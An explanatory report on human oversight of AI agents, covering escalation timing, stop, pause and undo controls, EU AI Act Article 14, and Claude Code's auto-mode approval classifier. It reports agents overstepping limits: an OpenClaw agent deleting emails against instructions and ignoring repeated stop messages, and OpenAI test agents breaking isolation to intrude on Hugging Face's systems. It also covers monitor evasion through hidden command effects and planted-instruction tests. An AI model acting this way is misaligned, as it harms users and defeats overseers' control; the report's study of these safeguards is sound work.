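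Newer models have since replaced all four. The simulated human treated any question that wasn't about a planted gap as irrelevant, including some that a real colleague might have welcomed. The gaps led to wrong answers rather than harm, so the results can't show how often an agent would ask before doing something dangerous.

Agents could not have asked all their questions at the start, because most gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the database gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An overseer who answers questions only at the start will therefore miss most of the important ones.

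Trinh and colleagues also rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions and using them to find gaps. It got better at both and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

In everyday use, agents already ask for human input often. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), then to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). Only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action.

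Anthropic takes the increase in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also leave more unspecified, so an agent might ask more questions even if it had little idea when it was likely to be wrong. To judge whether the stops help, researchers would need to know which ones changed the outcome and how often the agent carried on when it should have stopped.

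### When a monitoring program calls a worker

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. It involved 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. After two weeks of normal work, Alibaba gave 302 randomly chosen workers an agent that handled routine chats under their supervision. They still handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 workers worked without the agent.

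Two programs monitored the agent's chats, one for requests the agent could not handle and the other for signs of frustration. Either program could hand a chat to the supervising worker, who then had to finish it. Workers could also choose to take over a chat themselves.

The agent made routine chats about a sixth shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings for the chats these workers handled entirely themselves rose by 0.09 points. The workers switched away from those chats less often, presumably because the agent had taken over some of their work.

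To see when human takeovers helped, the researchers divided 11,069 of the agent's chats by how the human became involved. They matched each one with a similar chat that a worker without the agent had handled from start to finish:

| How the worker became involved | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who made contact again within a week | Rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
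| Alarm for frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (uncertain) | −0.524 |
| Worker never took over | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues report the changes in duration as +19.1%, +40.8%, +9.5% and −64.6%, because they treated differences in logarithms as percentages. This approximation is accurate only for small changes, so the table shows the figures converted to actual percentage changes.

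Human takeovers worked well after technical alarms. The estimated change in ratings was almost zero, and a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. After frustration alarms, chats took much longer and still ended worse. Workers also seemed to make less effort in these chats, sending an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical alarm. A language model rated the workers as proactive in 44.4% of these chats, compared with 57.5% after technical alarms, but as equally empathetic in both.

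Timing probably explains the difference. Technical alarms and workers' own takeovers tended to come early, while customers were still fairly calm. Frustration alarms came later, after the agent had annoyed the customer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that workers then saw little chance of rescuing the conversation and made less effort. When workers stepped in early on their own initiative, they put in about as much effort as after a technical alarm, which suggests that the state of the chat mattered more than who started the takeover.

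But Alibaba did not randomise the type of escalation or its timing. The researchers matched chats on the customer's first message, the type of problem, and the customer's and worker's histories. Chats that set off a frustration alarm had gone badly after that first message, whereas the chats they were matched with may have gone well. Some of the frustrated customers would have become frustrated with a human too, so the 0.928 points probably overstate the harm done by the agent and a late takeover. The overall drop of 0.41 points does not have this problem, because Alibaba chose at random which workers got the agent.

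The signs of lower effort may also appear because workers who join near the end of a chat have less left to write.

A direct test would give randomly chosen workers a more sensitive frustration alarm that called them earlier. It would also show how many extra calls the more sensitive alarm made.

In chats that no worker took over, ratings fell almost as much as they did among frustrated customers, although customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. The researchers suspect that people disliked the agent's style, in which case calling a worker would have improved the ratings without solving any more problems. But some of these customers may have been unhappy in ways that neither the program nor the worker noticed, so some escalations may have been missed.

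### When software predicts that a user would step in

The right moment to ask may differ between users. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as each completed 20 web tasks with an agent. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains more than 4,200 actions by people and agents. Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, state preferences they had left out, and handle web pages that the agent could not.

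The researchers sorted the participants into four styles. Hands-off users almost never intervened, and hands-on users did so often. Collaborative users made short corrections and gave control back. Takeover users waited until late in the task and then usually finished it themselves.

Guo and colleagues then trained two models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. They report that accuracy improved by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, with the better model rising from 23.9% to 85.3%. However, a program that always predicted "no intervention" would also have scored 85.3%, because users intervened in about one step in seven. The published scores imply that this model correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions in the test and gave 8 false alarms.

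The researchers also built the predictions into a working agent, which asked for help only when it predicted that the user would step in. Users rated it 36.8% higher on average than the earlier version, on questions about things such as effort, speed and sense of control. But only 16 people tried the new agent, and 12 of them had never used the old one. The researchers compared their ratings with earlier ratings from the original participants.

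Neither figure measures appropriate intervention. The first measures how well a model imitates users, including their mistakes, and the second measures how much people liked the result. Imitation could be dangerous where users tend to approve too much. A model trained on the decisions of Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands, would learn that people rarely object to such commands, so it would rarely ask about them. A hands-off user would likewise get almost no questions, though they may need them most. These predictions are better suited to preferences, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, than to deciding which risks an overseer should see.

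### How often should an agent ask for confirmation?

An agent can also ask for a human at planned points in a long task, whether or not anything seems wrong. Constant checks take time, but mistakes spread when checks are rare. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, an agent will get through ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

The researchers behind *When Should Users Check?* built a model that chooses the checkpoints. They first watched eight people supervise agents and found that most followed the same routine. They looked at the result, and if it was wrong they went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited for it to redo the rest. For each possible checkpoint, the model estimates

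expected time = time to check + P(mistake) × (time to find it and redo the work) + expected time for the remaining steps

The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the combination of checkpoints that takes the least time. In one example, a five-step task has success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and checking, inspecting or redoing any step takes the same time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the model schedules checks after the second, third and fifth. It skips the fourth because the agent is fairly reliable by then and the final check comes soon after.

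In the experiment with 48 people described earlier, intermediate checks reduced the time taken by 13.5% overall, but the effect depended on where the mistake was. The checks saved about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as filling a shopping cart, although agents often fail at these. A schedule of checks based on real error rates may therefore annoy people on the tasks where they trust the agent too much.

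The model minimises time rather than harm. It assumes that the user can redo any faulty step, which isn't true of a payment or a message to the wrong person. It also assumes that a user who checks will find the mistake, but in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight people, the user failed to identify a mistake. The researchers suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

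### Does asking less often make people listen more?

If an agent speaks up only occasionally, people may pay more attention when it does. An experiment on financial advice offers indirect evidence. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For one group, the AI gave advice every time. For the other, it gave none on two of the middle four decisions, after telling participants that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions:

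| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially skilled | 38.2% accepted the later advice | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The AI's silence clearly affected confident and less confident people differently, but the drop among less confident people could be due to chance. Silence seems to help confident people by preventing a decline in their acceptance of the AI's advice. On questions they had first answered wrongly, their acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always advised, but did not fall when it sometimes stayed silent.

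Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people get tired of comparing the AI's opinion with their own. Participants who got less advice did report less mental effort, but in the researchers' own analysis this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Also, on the two decisions where one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation for a different but equally good option. Some participants may have found this irritating, although the researchers found no sign that disagreements caused the decline.

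The AI's advice was always sound and it stayed silent at random times, so accepting more advice did no harm. If an agent proposed harmful actions, accepting more of its proposals would mean approving more unsafe ones. The experiment supports cutting pointless messages to experienced overseers, but it doesn't show that they would judge the remaining messages better.

### Takeover requests and reminders in cars

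Partly automated cars raise many of the same problems. A takeover request signals the driver to take back control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, which combines 129 studies, found that drivers responded faster when the request used sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal, and when the situation was more urgent. They responded more slowly when holding a phone or looking at something else. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with a 64.7% shorter response time.

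An agent should therefore make urgent requests noticeable even to an overseer who is looking at another window. But a fast response isn't necessarily a good one, because an overseer may need several minutes to understand what an agent has done over the past hour, whereas a driver can see the road within a second or two. Where possible, an agent should pause while it waits, which a moving car can't safely do. For handovers that a car can foresee, *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) recommends staged requests that use more than one sense. An agent could similarly warn an overseer that it will need a decision in ten minutes.

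Many cars also remind drivers to pay attention while the automation is on, and the warnings escalate if the driver does not react. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 first-time users of Tesla's Autopilot for a month. According to Malay Mail (2024), the drivers covered more than 19,300 kilometres and received 3,858 warnings. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

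Quartz reports that among drivers using partial automation, initial reminders became 26% more frequent between the first and fourth weeks, while escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel sooner after a warning ended. They had learned to respond promptly to reminders but did not need fewer of them. IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that many drivers quickly mastered the interval between reminders.

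Too little movement of the wheel triggered the reminders, whether or not the driver was watching the road. About half came when the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. An agent that regularly asks "Are you still there?" would have the same weakness, because a click shows that someone is present but not that they have looked at the agent's work. A question about the work would be harder to answer without looking at it.

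Drivers may stay more involved if they can make small corrections without turning off the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which drivers whose cars allowed shared steering were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations. But these drivers were predicting their own behavior, and people who choose such cars may differ from other drivers.

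### Automatic calls in hospitals

Some hospital staff see warning signs but hesitate to call a rapid response team because they would have to justify the call. Software that calls the team automatically could help by removing that burden, but the results have been mixed.

In 2014 Marin Kollef and colleagues published a randomised trial with 571 patients whose records had set off an automatic warning. For about half of them, the hospital sent the warning to its rapid response team. Sending the warning did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care, although those patients went home about a day earlier on average.

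A later system in California had better results. In 2020, Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported on 19 hospitals where software estimated each patient's risk of getting worse over the next 12 hours. Specially trained nurses in a remote centre reviewed the warnings and contacted the hospital's rapid response nurse when they were concerned. Patients who reached the warning level were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients had been before the system arrived. The hospitals introduced the system one after another without randomising patients, so other improvements in care may have contributed.

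The remote nurses protected ward staff from most false alarms, and the forecast gave everyone time to act. Alibaba's frustration alarm, by contrast, went directly to a worker who was often busy with other customers, usually after the conversation had already gone wrong. A company with many agents could copy the hospital by having a small team review warnings before they reach people doing other work, though nobody appears to have tested this with agents.

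### If overseers look only when called

Escalation may lead overseers to assume that silence means everything is fine. Suppose an agent takes 10 harmful actions among many harmless ones, and an overseer who watches without any escalations would stop 3 of them. Now add a system that escalates some of the harmful actions, and suppose that the overseer stops 75% of those:

| Harmful actions escalated (of 10) | Stopped if the overseer also keeps watching | Stopped if the overseer only answers calls |
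|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

A system that escalates only a quarter of the harmful actions helps an overseer who keeps watching, but leaves one who relies on it worse off than with no escalation. Under these assumptions, the system has to escalate more than 4 of the 10 harmful actions to make up for the lost attention. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, agents found fewer than 40% of the gaps in their instructions in six of the eight combinations of model and task. Agents that did about as badly at catching harmful actions would be too unreliable for an overseer to depend on, though missing a gap in the instructions is a different kind of failure.

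Making the system more sensitive reduces missed escalations but can make it ask too often. If the 10 harmful actions are among 1,000 and the system escalates 9 of them along with 5% of the harmless ones, the overseer gets 9 warranted calls and about 50 false alarms. After a few dozen false alarms, the overseer may well stop fewer than 75% of the harmful actions that the system escalates.

None of the agent experiments compared how closely people watched with and without escalations, so the size of the lost attention is unknown. Alibaba's workers took over 12.3% of the agent's chats on their own initiative, but nobody knows how many more they would have taken over without alarms. Drivers adapted to Tesla's reminders within a month. But an escalation might briefly make an overseer more alert, as a visible failure seemed to do for some of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*.

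Until someone runs that comparison, companies can check what their own agents miss by having a person review a random sample of the actions the agent did not escalate. They can then tell overseers how many of those actions should have been escalated. If overseers know that the agent asks about only half of its serious mistakes, they have a reason to keep checking the actions it doesn't ask about.

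## How should stop, pause and undo controls work?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, saw an AI agent deleting emails against instructions and could not stop it. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

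Yue's screenshot shows the exchange that followed. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from a phone what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it, as Krebs on Security (2026) also reported. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent had deleted hundreds of emails by then.

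One of the two missing controls was an approval step that the software enforced. Yue explained that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation and lost the instruction.

The other was a stop command that worked from the phone whatever the agent was doing. In version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list of phrases that halt the agent. The list now included "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" and "do not do that", which closely match Yue's messages, although the release notes do not mention the incident. The phrase still had to be the whole message, presumably so that "please stop the newsletters" would not halt the agent. "Stop don't do anything" is not among the phrases in the notes. With a stop button, an alarmed user would not have to guess the right words.

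People may also overlook a button that works. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident near Boston on 27 February, when a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Two riders briefly pulled at him, so at least some were willing to help and may not have thought of the button.

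### Pausing without shutting down

Herrmann distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends a process, from an intervention, which changes it for a limited time and then lets it resume. Restarting after an emergency stop can be slow and costly, so people tend to avoid using it and let the process run. An intervention gives them an alternative to ending the process or leaving it unchanged.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels, using the example of a car that parks itself for the first three. The last column below applies the levels to the agent that was merging duplicate customer records:

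| Level | What the user does | Herrmann's example | With the customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process, then lets it resume | Halts the parking until a group of children has passed | Pauses the merge to look at a suspicious pair |
| 2 | Takes over for a while | Parks by hand to keep the car off the ground around a tree | Merges the doubtful records by hand |
| 3 | Changes data or a rule for this job | Makes the car change direction further from the tree | Requires a matching email address as well as a matching name |
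| 4 | Changes a rule to see what happens | Raises the threshold for a heating alarm to see if the alarm was needed | Tries the stricter rule on 50 records |
| 5 | Changes a rule for a period in the future | Cuts back the garden watering for several days | Blocks merges until the sales report is finished |
| 6 | Changes several processes that affect each other | Delays several household appliances until the sun is out | Holds the merge, the invoices and the mailing list together |

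Higher levels require more planning and so more mental effort. Someone who pauses the car only has to decide when to let it continue, while someone who delays several appliances has to consider how each delay affects the others.

This design argument hasn't been tested. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, and writes that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind. Experiments are also difficult because the problems that call for an intervention are rare and hard to reproduce. None of the agent experiments described so far compared a pause with a full stop. Under the cost rule, overseers should be readier to intervene when stopping has smaller downsides, but a calculation can't show that real overseers would behave this way.

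A pause also helps only if the agent can take a correction and then carry on. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had agents that did not do this.

Herrmann wants interventions to end by themselves, so that nobody can forget to switch the system back. Some truck drivers turn off an automatic braking system when it reacts to cars joining the motorway, then forget to turn it on again. Herrmann proposes instead a button that suspends the system for a set time and shows when it is active again.

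Copying this feature directly could make an agent less safe. Automatic braking protects people, so it should come back on if the driver does nothing, but an agent that was deleting the wrong files should stay paused until the overseer tells it to continue. The timer is better suited to turning an agent's safeguards back on. It would have helped the Cursor user who turned off deletion protection for one job and never turned it back on.

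Repeated interventions can also show that the normal settings are wrong. Herrmann argues that if drivers press the button at every motorway entrance, someone should change the braking system. An overseer who keeps correcting the same mistake should likewise be able to turn the correction into a lasting rule.

### Controls in current products

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems, including commercial products and research prototypes. It describes two ways for a user to take control. The user can interrupt the agent by pausing or stopping it, or take over by working directly in the agent's environment, such as the web browser that OpenAI's Operator had been controlling. In Cocoa, a research prototype, the user can take over individual steps of the agent's plan.

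Operator also has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent directly on sensitive websites such as email and banking. Feng and colleagues warn that users who have to watch may still become distracted. Watch mode also gives little protection against an agent like Yue's, which worked through typed commands on a computer in another room.

Newer products let users correct an agent while it works. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for September describe this for some connections to OpenAI's models. The same version also resumes some interrupted tasks after a restart. That is convenient after a crash, but an overseer may restart a computer to stop an agent that is out of control. The software therefore needs to record whether the user or a fault ended the task, and resume it only after a fault.

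Overseers can also stop an agent by taking away its access. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which cancel a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or its access to tools. If Yue could have cancelled the agent's access to the mail account from the phone, its next command to the mail service would have failed, even with the agent still running.

Cancelling access matters more when there are many agents. In July 2026, during a hacking test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Pausing one agent would have achieved little. Perez adds that a capable agent may work against attempts to stop it,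 which is another reason to put the stop control outside the agent. Yue's agent seems to have had a simpler fault, since it had lost the instruction to wait.

### Stopping halfway through a task

Feng and colleagues leave open what should happen to an action already under way when the user presses stop. The agent could abort it immediately, finish the current step, or undo what it has done, and the right choice depends on the action.

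Suppose an agent is moving a folder of 1,000 files to another disk and the overseer stops it after 400. If the agent copies each file, checks the copy and only then deletes the original, every file still exists. But the folder is now split between two disks, and a program that needs all 1,000 files may fail. The overseer needs to know which files are where, and might want the agent to finish the move or bring the 400 files back. If the agent deletes originals before checking the copies, stopping at the wrong moment could destroy a file.

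If the overseer stops the agent after it has sent a payment order but before the bank replies, the money may or may not have left the account. If the overseer then restarts the task, the agent could pay twice. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank recognises a repeated order and ignores it. An undo button can't reverse a payment that has gone through, so the overseer has to ask the recipient for a refund.

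Programmers can group database changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent merging customer records worked in transactions of 50, stopping it would cancel the current group and leave the earlier groups complete. Stopping the agent would not correct those earlier groups, which may contain the same mistake.

A stop control has to be able to end a command that is already running, not just prevent the next one. The risk of letting the agent finish its current step depends on how large that step is. A comment in one of the commands in Yue's screenshot reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If the software treated that command as one step, finishing it would mean deleting all the old messages.

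An immediate halt can do harm too. Perez gives the example of chemical plants, which operators shut down in a fixed order because an abrupt stop can cause the release of material they are trying to prevent. Similarly, stopping an agent partway through a server update may leave the server unable to start. A sensible stop button would block all new actions on the first press and show what is unfinished, so that the overseer can choose to complete, reverse or abandon it. A second press would end everything at once. The developer would have to work out in advance which tasks need an orderly shutdown, because an overseer in a hurry can't be expected to know.

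### Does undo make overseers more careful or less?

Practitioners seem to consider whether they can reverse an action before they allow it. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 practitioners between June and August 2026. One was wary of deletions, preferred to do them personally, and relied on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of files. An agent had once asked this practitioner for permission to delete an entire C drive.

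The survey that followed found similar caution about destructive actions. Of the 107 practitioners, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% would never allow it. These answers are only a rough guide to how people think about reversibility, because a deleted file may be easy to restore, while nobody can take back a password that an agent has read and sent to a stranger. The paper recommends that requests state whether and how the user can reverse the action, and that irreversible actions get stronger warnings or an extra confirmation.

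Undo could also make overseers check less. Three of the interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment, where it could do limited damage. That may be sensible, because reading every request carefully wastes time if the overseer can repair any mistake in a minute. But undo only helps if somebody notices the mistake while the old version still exists.

Take the company that would lose 100 hours to wrongly merged records and two hours by stopping the agent. Without undo, it should stop the agent whenever the chance of harm is above 2%. Now suppose that a backup cuts the repair to one hour if someone notices in time, which happens with probability q. The average loss from a bad merge becomes

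q × 1 + (1 − q) × 100 hours

If staff notice 90% of bad merges in time, a bad merge wastes 10.9 hours on average, and stopping the agent is worthwhile only when the risk of a bad merge is above about 18%. If they notice half, the average loss is 50.5 hours and the threshold is about 4%. An overseer who assumes that undo always works will expect a bad merge to waste one hour, which is less than the two hours that stopping takes, so they will never stop the agent.

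The assumption that people will notice mistakes is doubtful. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the silent defects even while they were checking the work. If undo also leads people to check less, the chance that they notice a mistake (q) will fall further, and undo will protect them less than they think.

Being able to resume the agent has the opposite effect, because a mistaken stop then wastes less time. If the company lost only six minutes by pausing and resuming, the threshold with a 90% chance of noticing would fall from 18% to just under 1%. A product that can restore files but can't resume a task may therefore discourage overseers from stepping in, while one that offers both could make them quicker to do so. These predictions assume a calculating overseer, and none of the experiments described so far tested them. A direct test would give some overseers an undo button,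 some a resume button, some both and some neither, then measure how often they checked the agent's work and how often they stopped it.

Until then, an interface can at least avoid overstating its protection by listing which changes the overseer can reverse and until when. Gmail normally keeps messages in its trash for 30 days. The commands in Yue's screenshot refer to Gmail and to moving messages to the "trash", so the emails may have been recoverable even though the agent would not stop.

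### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these controls compulsory for high-risk AI systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly
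- remain aware of automation bias
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These duties were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them that summer. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a regulated product or part of one. An agent that tidies a private inbox would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not have required a stop button for Yue.

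The article requires suppliers to make intervention possible, but this doesn't ensure that anyone will intervene. Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of problems with agents were no more careful about approving requests. Under the amending law, companies also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to support them in learning about it.

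Perez argues that the law treats stopping as a technical feature when it is also a question of authority. Article 14 does not define a safe state. Another provision requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have "reason to consider" that it presents a risk. But the Act does not specify who may order the suspension, what evidence they need, or when the system may start again. Of the 40 laws and other governance documents Perez examined, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covered these points.

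A dispute in June 2026 illustrates all three. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, though it argued that the weakness was narrow and already known. It restored access in stages after training a filter to block the method. The dispute was over who should decide to stop the models and on what grounds, since Anthropic could technically stop them throughout.

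Perez also had two language models classify reports from a public database of AI incidents. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents analyzed. This figure does not measure how often overseers fail to intervene, because people are less likely to report a case in which someone stopped the system before it did harm. The analysis is more useful for showing what was missing when a stop had been possible but did not happen. Usually, this was legal authority for harms such as fraud and biased risk scores, and the technical ability to stop the system for agents and physical harms, as it was for Yue.

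An employer can decide who may pause its own agents, and who may resume or reverse their work, without waiting for the law. In the customer database example, the company could let anyone who works with the records pause the agent on suspicion alone, since a pause loses little if the agent can resume. It could let only someone who has looked at the records resume or reverse the merge, because a mistake at that point could cause the damage that the pause prevented.

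## Should an automated check replace human approval?

If software can approve an agent's actions, improving approval requests may be the wrong priority. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers refused 13.6%. Anthropic has acted on this result. According to its *Choose a permission mode*, new interactive sessions of Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every subscription.

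### How the check in Claude Code works

Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or make the agent ask for approval. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder. A second language model, the classifier, allows or blocks nearly every other action, including most shell commands.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a bad command. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker could have planted instructions.

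Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an automated check with two stages. A quick filter leans towards blocking, and the classifier then reasons at more length about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut needless blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

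Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic's changes. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. That is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it.

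When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. The requests that reach the user may therefore be mostly false alarms, which could get users into the habit of approving them. Approving is also the quickest way to get auto mode back, since it resumes immediately. The fallback also can't catch a harmful action that the classifier allows, because only blocks trigger it.

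### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

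Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved harm of severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was lower with auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic did not assign people to the two modes at random. Auto mode was optional at the time, and the company had warned users that it could not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions would have included more work on live databases, where an agent can do serious harm. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because people who use auto mode may leave the agent alone with longer tasks.

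The comparison also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then appear in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic reports neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

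Nearly half of active users had written rules that let some shell commands run without an approval request, so some of the harm in manual-approval sessions may have come from commands nobody saw.

Using a model as the grader is a further weakness. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) warns that language models can favour outputs like their own when evaluating. If the grader had the same blind spots as the classifier, it would miss the harms the classifier let through, and auto mode would look safer than it was. Anthropic does not report checking the grades against human judgement.

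### Harm that the command does not reveal

Outside researchers found auto mode's design much less effective when the danger was hidden. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on 682 programming tasks in which an agent could leak data, delete files or weaken security while doing a legitimate job. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of the tasks with no approval step and in 14.8% with auto mode. They also built 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of these with no approval step and in 62.7% with auto mode.

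The researchers ran Anthropic's software with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so these are not failure rates for the product Anthropic sells. They are better evidence of what any classifier can learn from a command's text. For example, "make clean && make" normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but in one project a separate file redefines "clean" to also delete the source code. A person who read that command in an approval request wouldn't see the danger either, so the result doesn't support returning to ordinary requests.

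Before approving a command, the paper's own system, Caper, saves the state of an isolated workspace, runs the command there, and gives a language model a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the saved state. Under Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with hidden dangers. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, while the same model without the report blocked 61.8%. A decision typically took about three seconds.

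Caper can't undo a message or payment that has left the workspace, so the researchers cut off network access while it ran. A malicious program might also behave well until it is outside the test environment, a case they did not test. They also didn't show the reports to people. But a report of what a command did resembles the consequence statement that helped people refuse harmful actions in the invoice experiment, so the same technology could improve human approval too.

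### Does human review have to decay?

The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, expects people who approve agents' actions to start well but "pretty quickly" do a poor job. He compares them to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency.

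Amazon relies more on limiting what agents can do. It forbids some destructive actions, caps each agent's permissions and narrows them further for each task. Every agent has its own identity, so the logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf. The person who deployed an agent remains responsible for what it does.

Brandwine argues from experience and analogy rather than from measurements of people overseeing agents. Amazon also still uses human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after an incident that involved bad advice from an agent and led to lost orders. The two policies are compatible, because an engineer examining a finished change has a different task from a user approving hundreds of separate commands.

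In an August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues agree that repeated approval wears people out, but they blame how companies design agents. An agent's user has to judge each action like an expert and follow steps that appear faster than anyone can read them. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train agents, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, the training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

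The position paper's remedies include grouping related actions for joint review, rotating overseers between tasks, and giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's output. It also supports automated checks for properties that need no judgement, but only as a supplement to human review. Because people who rarely examine the work could lose the skill to judge the hard cases that software passes to them, the paper recommends regular practice without AI. It does not test these remedies on people who oversee agents.

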